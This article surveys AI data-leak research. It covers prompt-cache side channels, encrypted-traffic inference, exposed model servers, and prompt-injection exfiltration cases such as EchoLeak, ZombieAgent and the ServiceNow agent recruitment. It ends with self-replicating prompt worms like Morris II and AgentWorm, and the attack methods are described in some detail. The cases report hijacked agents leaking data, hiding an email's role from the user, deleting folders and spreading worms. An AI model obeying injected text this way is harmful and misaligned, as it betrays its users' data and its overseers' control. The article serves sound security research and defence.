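Before a model can answer, the server has to process every token of the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as long instructions, so servers keep the results for recent prompts in a cache. In most language models, the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. When a new prompt starts the same way as a cached one, the server can reuse the results for the part they share, and the first word of the answer arrives sooner.

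If all customers share one cache, that speed can reveal information about other customers' prompts. For example, an attacker who has what looks like a law firm's confidential prompt template can send it and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else sent the same text recently, although it doesn't reveal who.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent, and compared response times for prompts with and without a cached beginning. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results.

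The researchers couldn't recover an unknown prompt token by token. One wrong guess makes every later one fail, because the cache matches only exact prefixes. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second test of the same guess may detect the attacker's own first attempt.

Commercial providers now generally keep a separate cache for each account, workspace or organisation, but relays can undo this separation. A relay forwards its customers' requests to many model providers, often through a single account with each, so the provider treats all the relay's customers as one. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept customers' caches separate when accessed directly. Through OpenRouter, a large relay, Groq reported cache hits across accounts every time and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of requests. Fireworks' response times also showed sharing. The sharing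 disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, tested 28 models that made up 80.5% of OpenRouter's eligible traffic. Twelve of them, carrying 33.7% of the traffic, let one account detect another's cached text. Measuring response times was mostly unnecessary because the replies include the number of tokens that came from the cache. The researchers also tested five open-source programs for running a relay, and none separated customers by default.

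They got further than Gu and colleagues in recovering text. On one live route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a test text they had planted, or 16 bits of information. That is enough to identify one text among 65,536 possibilities, but far too little to read a stranger's message. The attacker must also know the beginning of the prompt, and that known part must be long enough for the provider to cache, often 1,024 tokens. Prompts from popular coding assistants meet this requirement because they start with public instructions, followed by the user's private request.

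Gu and colleagues suggested delaying fast replies so that they look slow. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that this isn't enough, because servers process waiting requests in batches and don't pause while work remains. When one request skips some work, every request behind it in the queue moves up. In one test, skipping 1,024 tokens of work in one request made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore send small requests around a guess and watch when those finish, even if the server delays the reply to the guess itself.

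With recorded traffic at up to half the server's capacity, an attacker needed only one guess to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. The advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text was there minus the probability of giving that answer when it wasn't. Cutting the advantage to 0.1 took random delays about ten times as long as the time the cache saved, which outweighs the benefit of caching. Sun and Xiao ran these tests on their own servers, and the attack works only where customers still share a cache.

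Separate caches are still the reliable fix. Sun and colleagues estimate an extra cost of 1.7% to 2.5% if a relay shares the public instructions and separates only what follows them.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer on the network, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi, can't read an encrypted conversation. But the usual encryption adds a fixed amount to each message, so

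size of the encrypted message = size of the original + constant.

Chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If each message contains one token, the message's size reveals the token's length. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model could use these lengths to guess the words. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

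McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic of a user's question. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. On a scale where a perfect classifier scores 100%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71% for the most resistant model.

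The paper also projects that, for 17 models, an observer could identify 20% of the conversations on the topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned it. This projection is fragile because if the observer wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other conversations, only about one flag in six would be right. Testing on 11,716 unrelated questions is not enough to show that the true error rate is much lower than that.

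By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some other providers had declined to do so. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each message. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Still, McDonald and Bar Or judge that it probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable.

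*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measures what classifiers can infer from encrypted traffic alone. They identified the model, out of ten, with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of request, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy. When several agents worked together, a classifier recognised the type of task up to 90.7% of the time. The tests used small open models on the researchers' own server, and the classifiers chose from a fixed list of possibilities, so the figures don't show how well commercial services' fixes work.

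### Servers and databases left open

Some systems leak because their owners put them on the internet without a password. Scans keep finding more publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own machines. Counts vary with the method. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports more than 25,000 in April 2026. The same search had found 1,139 seven months earlier, but the search engine had also become better at recognising these servers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint project with Censys, another security company, found 175,000, which is probably a running total from months of scans rather than the number open at one time.

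An open server that runs only a public model has little to leak, although strangers can use its computing power. The risk is greater if the model can call tools. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the 175,000 exposed servers supported tool calling, which can include running code and fetching live data.

A flaw in the server software can also expose the data that passes through it. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed an Ollama flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory without logging in. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the memory could contain access keys, standing instructions and other users' conversations. Ollama had released a fix in February, but server owners had to install it. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, though some may already have had the fix.

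Vector databases hold more of what an attacker would want. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes organisations that loaded documents into RAG systems without considering where the data would end up, and cites uranium mining documents that anybody could search. Chroma, a popular free vector database, can run without a login. UpGuard, a security company, found that exposed Chroma databases were much rarer than exposed databases of older kinds, but increasing. Strangers can sometimes change an exposed database as well as read it, so they could plant a false passage and alter the genuine ones that contradict it.

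## How does a hijacked assistant send private data to an outsider?

A company's internal assistant usually answers only employees, so an outsider can't query it to extract data. The outsider can instead use exfiltration, planting text that makes the assistant send out the data while it handles an employee's request.

### Three ingredients

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three properties that together make this kind of theft possible:

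- *Private data.* The assistant can read something that the attacker can't, such as a mailbox.
- *Outside content.* Text that the attacker controls reaches the model.
- *A way out.* The assistant can do something that the attacker can observe from outside.

A hijacked assistant can send out data through a picture's web address as well as by email. When a browser loads a picture, it sends the picture's full address to the server that hosts it, and servers normally log these requests. If the assistant writes a picture address that ends in a password and the browser tries to load it, the server's owner gets the password, even if no picture exists at that address.

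Removing any one ingredient stops the attack. Suppose the Lisbon hotel's brochure contains a hidden instruction to send the hotel the company's travel budget. An assistant that can't open the budget has nothing to send, and one that never reads the brochure never receives the instruction. An assistant that can do both but can't send data outside the company may wrongly include the budget in its answer to the employee, but the hotel won't receive it. Removing an ingredient works however poorly the model resists hidden instructions, whereas a filter has to recognise the attack. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

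People want assistants that can read private data, take in outside content and send information out. A mailbox connector provides the first two at once. A connector to the code-sharing site GitHub provided all three, because it could read strangers' posts, open private code and publish changes. Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of flaw between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. This defence requires knowing every such channel, which is difficult. Check Point Research, for example, found a hidden outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code.

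### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send out a company's data. The attacker needed no account, and the victim didn't have to click on anything, so the attack, EchoLeak, was called "zero-click". It could work only if the victim asked Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email.

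The instructions in Aim's email got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts because they appeared to address the human reader and never mentioned AI, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Aim didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't tune the text to the retriever. Instead, it sent a long email with sections on many ordinary office subjects and repeated the instructions in each. A system that splits documents into passages would store such an email at many points in the embedding space. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

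Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. The email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive item in the model's context, so one question could expose anything Copilot had loaded for that conversation, though not everything the employee could open. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside it.

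Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them. In Aim's first version of the attack, the employee had to click on the link. Aim then replaced the link with an image, which the browser loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved sites, but Aim found that a Microsoft Teams service on the list would pass the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, which hid the source from the employee.

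*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, reported a year earlier. A phishing email made the product search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The victim still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations rated the flaw as easy to exploit over a network without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the flaw reaches beyond the vulnerable component and has a small effect on data integrity.

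Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that Copilot should never have placed strangers' email in the same context as internal documents without firmly separating them. They write that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the company in some situations, which could make it miss relevant information. They call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product it targeted was real, but only researchers are known to have used the exploit.

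### Three other ways in

Later cases combined the same ingredients differently.

| Case | What the victim had to do | Boundary that failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Between strangers' email and internal data | Treated it as a flaw and fixed it |
| Reprompt | Click on a link | Between what a user types and what a link contains | Treated it as a flaw and fixed it |
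| ZombieAgent | Ask ChatGPT to do something with email | Between reading an email and opening addresses in it | Treated it as a flaw and fixed it |
| ServiceNow agents | Have an agent process a ticket | Between the rights of the ticket's author and those of its reader | Called it intended and changed the documentation |

Varonis' *Reprompt*, from January 2026, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. A web address can contain a question that the assistant's page submits as soon as it opens. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, so checking the site's name wouldn't have helped. The security company Tenable had reported the same entry route in ChatGPT in April 2025, and OpenAI fixed it for all users that month, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*.

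Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from its web requests, but it checked only the first request, so a repeat of the same request went through. The attacker's server could then send further instructions based on what it had already received, so nobody could tell from the link what data the attacker would take. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

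Reprompt didn't affect the business version of Copilot, but five months later Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack on that version that used the same entry point. Copilot made images in its answers harmless only after it had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested them. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, an approved site that passed it on. Microsoft had closed a relay through Teams after EchoLeak, but Bing could still serve as one. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and describes it as fully mitigated in its advisory.

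ZombieAgent followed a similar repair at OpenAI. Its predecessor, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, from the security company that found both flaws, got around this with an email that supplied a separate address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT changed none of them, but it spelled out the data through its choice of which to open. If a model can choose freely among *n* addresses, each request can carry

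log₂ *n* bits.

Each request leaks one character from a set of 26 letters, ten digits and a marker for spaces, which is about 5.2 bits. A rule against editing addresses therefore slows the leak but doesn't stop it.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat (Goodin, 2026, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*). This fix is better than the earlier one because it restricts where the request can go, not just how the address is written.

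Radware also combined the attack with memory poisoning. In this version, the user had to share a file with ChatGPT once. The file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each new message. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after a connector in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use a connector after using its memory.

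### A ticket that recruits other agents

The ServiceNow case involves an attacker who already has a little access. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets, among other things, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share out work. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that looks for security weaknesses in business software, created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's. The attack then went like this:

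1. The user wrote a ticket with an instruction in its description, asking any agent that read it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. That agent couldn't edit records, so the system found another agent that could.
4. The second agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents, using the administrator's rights.
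5. The user opened their own ticket and read them.

The attacker received the data through their own ServiceNow ticket, which they were allowed to read. Because the data never left ServiceNow, blocking outside websites would have made no difference. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out of the company and to make an ordinary user an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

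By default, the software puts agents published to the same channel into one team and lets them discover each other (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow told Costello that this behavior was intended, then updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk. The feature was still on by default in February 2026, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. ServiceNow did quickly fix another flaw that Costello's team reported, which let an attacker impersonate a user with only their email address.

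ServiceNow's position is reasonable, because agents that can't call on each other are less useful, and customers can require a person to approve sensitive actions. But the default setting still has a weakness that many administrators won't know about. Costello thinks the feature should be off until customers turn it on.

### Demonstrations mistaken for thefts

Researchers carried out all of these attacks using test accounts or their own systems. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ShadowLeak wasn't evidence of a campaign against real victims.

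An AI-generated summary of ZombieAgent in the OECD's incident monitor states that data thefts had already occurred (OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026)), but Radware's technical report describes only its own tests. The confusion may come from the press release by Radware (2026), in which an executive says attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot around AI agents. The legal notice at the end of the release gives that sentence as an example of a forward-looking statement.

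Still, the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody used the flaw than it would be for older kinds of attack. ZombieAgent's requests left from OpenAI's servers, so they would not have appeared in logs on the employee's computer or in the company's network traffic. A customer would have had to rely on OpenAI to find out whether somebody had used the flaw. Criminals have stolen data through AI agents' tools in other cases, which is why MITRE labels that technique Realized.

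### Hiding data inside embeddings

A company could keep all outside content away from its assistant and still lose data to an employee. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) considers an engineer who can add material to a RAG system and read backups of its vector database, but can't get the documents past the company's leak detection. The engineer encodes the secret in small changes to the stored embeddings, and searches still return the right documents. An accomplice who obtains a backup and knows how the engineer made the changes can decode the secret.

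Ordinary leak detection looks for recognisable content, such as account numbers, in files and network traffic. An embedding from the OpenAI model in Wanger's tests is a list of 3,072 numbers and contains no text for the software to match. Wanger examined seven widely used vector databases and search tools and found that none checks by default whether someone has altered the embeddings.

A company could look for embeddings with unusual numbers. Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on clean embeddings and found that they caught crude changes. When the attacker added enough random noise to lower the average similarity between altered and original embeddings to 0.87, one detector separated the two perfectly. Rotation was much harder to catch. If **R** is a rotation and **u** and **v** are embeddings, then

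‖**Rv**‖ = ‖**v**‖ and (**Ru**) · (**Rv**) = **u** · **v**,

so the lengths of the embeddings and the similarities between them stay the same. With small rotations, both detectors did no better than guessing. The first test used only 68 passages, but Wanger got the same result on two public collections with more than 26,000 between them.

An attacker who hides data in an embedding by rotating its numbers in pairs can store up to ⌊*d*/2⌋ · *b* bits, where *d* is how many numbers the embedding has and *b* is the number of bits per pair. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* puts the maximum at about 1,920 bytes per embedding, or ten bits per pair for this model. But the changes become detectable well below that limit. With 256 bytes hidden in each embedding, one detector rated the altered embedding as more suspicious than a clean one about 92% of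 the time, and with 512 bytes, at least 99% of the time. Even at 256 bytes per embedding, a one-megabyte file would take about 4,000 embeddings.

An engineer who can take a whole backup may not need to hide anything, since the backup often includes the passages in plain text. Wanger replies that copying a whole database is conspicuous, while an insider who hides the data can choose particular documents and send them with routine traffic. The method therefore seems most relevant to organisations that store the text outside the database and watch for large transfers.

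Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, cryptographically signs each embedding when the system creates it, so any later change invalidates the signature. This does not help if the attacker can get an altered embedding signed. Since the engineer in this scenario can already write to the pipeline that creates the embeddings, the company would have to give someone else control of the signing step and its key.

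## How can a prompt copy itself from one system to another?

The attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT affected the people who received the attacker's text, and the attacker needed another email or link to reach anyone else. With a self-replicating prompt, the victim's assistant writes the next copy and passes it on. The next recipient gets the text from a colleague instead of a stranger, so a filter that screens only outside email would miss it. Each move from one system to the next is called a hop. A prompt that keeps making hops behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads to new machines, often without any action by their users.

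Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the best-known self-copying prompt, Morris II, and named it after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988 (*Here Comes The AI Worm*, 2024). Morris II is a piece of text in an email, not a program like the original worm.

### Storage, retrieval, reproduction, transmission

Morris II spreads between email assistants that search their users' past correspondence before writing. If the Lisbon hotel's brochure contained such a prompt, it could spread like this:

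1. *Storage.* The hotel emails the brochure to the travel desk. The assistant there adds it to the store of emails it searches, as it does with all new mail.
2. *Retrieval.* Somebody at the travel desk asks the assistant to draft an email to the accounts department. The retriever returns the hotel's email along with other past emails.
3. *Reproduction.* The model follows the instructions in the hotel's email. Its draft contains an ordinary message, private details from the other retrieved emails and a full copy of the prompt.
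4. *Transmission.* The travel desk sends the email. The assistant in accounts stores it, and the cycle can start again there.

The prompt can also spread through a reply. If accounts emails the travel desk first, the travel desk's assistant uses that email as its search query, and the reply it drafts carries the prompt back to accounts.

Cohen and colleagues list four properties that make an application a possible target:

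- It accepts input from users.
- It keeps adding new material to its document store.
- It can exchange messages with the same application on other people's machines.
- It uses RAG to write those messages.

They think the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Google Workspace have all four. To avoid releasing a worm, they tested only an assistant they had built. EchoLeak later showed that Copilot would retrieve a stranger's email and act on it, but nobody made it send copies of the email to others.

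### What the prompt contains

A self-replicating prompt of this kind has three parts. The first, *j*, is a jailbreak that gets the model to obey the rest. The second, *r*, is an instruction to copy the prompt into the output, and the third, *m*, describes the harmful task. For a model *G*, the condition is

*G*(*pre*₁ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *suf*₁) → *pre*₂ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*₂ ‖ *suf*₂,

where ‖ joins texts, *pre* and *suf* are harmless text before and after, and *p*₂ is the result of the harmful task, such as a list of private details. The three working parts come out exactly as they went in, so the output can serve as the next input. After *n* − 1 passages through a model, the text is

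*pre*ₙ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*ₙ ‖ *suf*ₙ.

The harmless text changes with each email, and the list of private details changes because each mailbox holds different ones.

The model can meet this condition by copying the prompt, which is already in its context. Attackers who extract documents from a RAG system rely on the same ability. Cohen and colleagues consider the jailbreak the only difficult part to write, and point out that people share jailbreaks freely online. Many different texts would work, so a filter that blocks one exact wording wouldn't stop the others.

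The user or the email program decides who receives the email, and the prompt can't influence that, so Morris II doesn't send the stolen details back to its author. Cohen and colleagues say it is meant to embarrass people by exposing their information to their contacts, or to spread spam, propaganda or phishing links. An attacker who wrote to an infected user again might receive some private details in the reply, but the attack doesn't depend on this.

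### What the Enron test measured

Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II on the Enron email archive. They picked 20 employees at random, built a store for each from 100 of that person's emails, half sent and half received, and added the worm to every store. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, then wrote 3,000 drafts. A third were written from a subject line alone, a third expanded a short text, and a third replied to a received email.

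A draft counted as a success if the retriever had returned the worm and the draft contained both an exact copy of the prompt and at least one private item. With 20 emails in the context, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts met these conditions. The rate was lower for drafts written from a subject line; the worm's opening was about Enron, which subject lines seldom mentioned. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an infected assistant would pass on the worm about once in every five emails.

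That estimate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. Each search returned 20 of about 100 emails, so a random retriever would have returned the worm 20% of the time. In separate tests, the worm did no better than chance. When the system returned 60% of the mailbox, the results included the worm 57% of the time with Google's embedding model, 35% with a medium-sized open one and 20% with a small one. In a mailbox of 20,000 emails, 20 results would be 0.1% of the total, so the attacker would have to match the worm's text to likely requests much more closely.

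An attacker can make the system more likely to retrieve the email by choosing how it opens. When the system retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included the worm 77% of the time if the email began with the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, but only about 20% of the time if it began with general thanks for people's efforts. An attacker who knows which company to target can therefore get the worm retrieved more often than one who sends the same email to everybody.

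Reproduction was far more reliable than retrieval. To test it, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm from one employee to the next. At every hop, they placed the worm in the context themselves, along with between 9 and 99 genuine emails, and treated the model's draft as the email the next employee received. More than 90% of the drafts contained both the prompt and private details through the eleventh hop. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth hop, depending on how many emails the model had to read.

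The model also made a large difference. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt almost perfectly through all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped to 64% by the last hop. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and the results don't show how often current models would comply.

No person read the drafts in either test. Cohen and colleagues call the attack "zero-click" because a recipient doesn't have to open a link or a file, but a user still sends the draft in the design they describe. A user who read the draft before sending it would probably notice a list of confidential details at the end. The risk is greater if the assistant sends replies by itself.

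A revised version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), appeared at a computer security conference and renamed the worm RAGworm. According to the abstract on the first author's page, each infected client infected 20 new ones within one to three days. The 2024 paper also proposes a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which looks for similarities between a model's input and output.

### Copies made by the attacker's server

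A hostile email can also spread without the model copying it. Radware describes a version of ZombieAgent, the attack on ChatGPT, in which an email contains an instruction to collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server. The server then emails the same message to each address.

Ordinary software makes the copies, so every copy is exact. The attacker can also change the text or choose which addresses to use. But the spread depends on the attacker's server, and it stops if a provider shuts the server down or the assistant can no longer send addresses to it. Morris II spreads without its author's involvement after the first email, so it doesn't have this weakness, but its author can't stop it either.

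### Teams of agents

Morris II can spread only when somebody asks for a draft that resembles the stored email. In a team of agents working on one task, a prompt can spread without this delay because each agent's output goes straight to the next as input.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) applies the idea to such teams. Suppose one agent reads web pages, another searches a company database and a third runs code. The first agent reads a page with a hidden prompt. It abandons its own task, follows the prompt and includes a copy in its message to the second agent, which does the same.

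Unlike Morris II, the prompt in this attack carries a running note of stolen data. Each agent adds whatever data it can reach and passes on the longer note. When the prompt reaches an agent with a suitable tool, such as the one that runs code, that agent can send the note to the attacker. No single agent needs both access to private data and the ability to send it out, so a company that splits these between agents isn't necessarily safe.

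Chang, Bao and colleagues saw a similar effect in their mailbox experiment, where GPT-4o ran a hostile program far more often in a team than alone.

### AgentWorm

Both of these designs leave the agent unchanged. Morris II acts only when the retriever returns it, and an infection in a team of agents may end when the task does. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote the prompt into a file that an agent loads every time it starts. The agent loads this file whatever the user asks about, so the prompt no longer has to rank in the retriever's top *k*.

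The target was OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own computer. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, edit files and take part in group chats on more than 50 messaging services. OpenClaw keeps the agent's operating rules in an ordinary text file, which the agent can edit, and adds them to the model's instructions at the start of each session. It doesn't check who wrote each line.

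In the attack, an infected agent shares a group chat with an uninfected one and persuades it to add lines to its rules by presenting them as part of the normal setup. When the second agent next starts, it reads those lines as its own instructions and carries out the attacker's task. One of the added rules makes it pass the text on whenever it replies or uses a tool in a shared chat. The attacker needs only the same access as any chat member, plus a web page or an account for publishing add-ons.

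Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of delivering the text:

- *Web page.* The infected agent posts a link to a page that contains the lines.
- *Add-on skill.* It recommends a skill, a package that gives agents a new ability, from OpenClaw's public marketplace. The skill's setup procedure adds the lines.
- *Direct message.* It sends the lines in the chat, then checks whether the other agent copied them correctly.

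They combined each route with three harmful tasks: collecting details about the computer, wasting its resources and fetching further commands from the attacker. They ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, for a total of 2,250. The infected agent could continue the conversation for up to eight turns and try up to three times. A trial succeeded if the lines were in the file, the task ran after a restart and the agent's answer to a routine request in a new chat contained the worm.

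| Model | Web page | Add-on skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 is the clearest example of why the skill route matters, because it rejected most changes from web pages and direct messages but accepted the same kind of change from a skill nine times out of ten. Agents have a reason to trust a skill's instructions, since following them is how a skill gets installed. But the 82% may be too high for real use, because the researchers installed the skill packages before the trials began, which probably leaves out cases where an agent or its owner would have declined to install one.

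The attack succeeded more often when the attacker could retry. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. For GLM-5, the rate rose only from 48% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to chance, because a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time.

In their results, success also varied with the harmful task, which contradicts their conclusion that it depends on the route and not on the task. When GLM-5 received the worm by direct message, the attack succeeded 62% of the time if the task was to collect details about the computer and 16% if it was to fetch the attacker's commands. Some models' compliance evidently depends on what the added lines would make them do.

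Refusing the harmful task didn't always stop the worm from spreading. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, saved the worm's text in 65% of trials, passed it on in 55%, and carried out the task in 48%. Some of its agents therefore spread the worm without carrying out the task, and a safeguard that only checks for dangerous commands would miss them.

In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times, and no agent removed the lines from the file. The harmful task ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

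### How far AgentWorm travelled

To measure how far the worm would spread, Zhang and colleagues started 30 chains for each route and stopped counting after five hops.

| Route | Average length of chain | Success at each hop |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Add-on skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

When a worm spreads through a web page or a skill, agents pass on only a link or a name, so every new victim receives the same original text. When it spreads through direct messages, a model has to write the text out again each time, and small changes accumulate. For example, an instruction that began as an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a fellow agent, and the setup steps grew vaguer until an agent ignored them. Changed wording makes the worm harder to detect by searching for an exact text, but also less persuasive.

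Zhang and colleagues describe earlier self-replicating attacks as limited to a single hop, which understates Morris II, since Cohen and colleagues simulated 20 hops. AgentWorm adds a test on a real, widely used program in its default configuration and an infection that survives a restart. The chats were still artificial. All the agents ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a relay, and no owners were present who might have noticed their agents recommending the same skill to everybody.

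The chain tests also appear to have used only MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest of the five to infect. None of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, and report comparable infection rates after adapting the text.

### Crossing from one program to another

Adapting the text is an obstacle for a worm, because an attacker can't do it by hand at every hop. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a study from May 2026, tried to remove the obstacle by studying what different agent programs have in common. They describe a persistent infection as three events in order:

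*W*(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ *A*(*t*₃)

An infection through a file happens in three steps. An agent writes text that an attacker has influenced into the file, the program later loads the file back into a model's context, and the model then takes a risky action, such as changing its settings or messaging another agent. A file that no model ever reads again can't carry an infection, however much hostile text it contains. Zha and Wang therefore argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an agent, whereas security rules for ordinary software usually treat writing as the greater threat to a system's integrity.

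The paper presents a program that searches an agent's source code for files that could complete this sequence. The program found 31 such files in three open-source agent frameworks. Five of them enter the model's context as part of its standing instructions, and the other 26 enter as though the user had written them. Models followed hostile text more often when it appeared as the user's words, probably because they treat those as a request to act on now. The paper describes the two rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

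The most useful files for an attacker were lists of scheduled tasks. Some agents run at intervals, read such a list and decide whether anything needs doing. Text that an attacker plants in the list reaches the model without a new message or a restart. If the agent then posts an update in a shared chat, other agents may read it and save it to their own lists.

Zha and Wang also worked on the problem that weakened AgentWorm's direct messages. Agents summarise conversations and compress their notes, so a text that works only in its exact wording may not survive for long. In their method, one model proposes a text, a second summarises or paraphrases it as an agent would, and a third judges whether the result would still have the intended effect. The process repeats until the meaning survives. This relaxes the condition that Cohen and colleagues set for Morris II, since the output needs to contain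 only a text that has the same effect on the next model, rather than the same *j*, *r* and *m*.

Zha and Wang report using texts of this kind to create three-hop chains across different frameworks without changing the text for each one. They also report that an agent with few permissions could get one with more permissions to act for it, much as the ServiceNow agents did. They withheld the frameworks' names, the attack texts and the measurements for individual files because the developers were still working on fixes, so other researchers can't yet check how reliable the three-hop chains are.

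### Self-copying prompts in OpenAI's simulations

People designed all of these prompts, or at least the methods that produced them, for a particular kind of target. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", a post about examples that an AI attacker had found. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to 27 June.

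The attacker belonged to a project called GPT-Red, which OpenAI describes as a model that sends another model a prompt, observes the response and tries again until it reaches a goal. The Chinese trade site CBINEWS quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added a goal to the attacker's training, which was to make the target repeat the injection where others could read it. The result shows that an automated search can produce self-copying prompts when given that goal.

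Three of the examples involved files and chat messages:

- A user asked for a spreadsheet based on a set of data. The data contained a false system warning, and the agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file.
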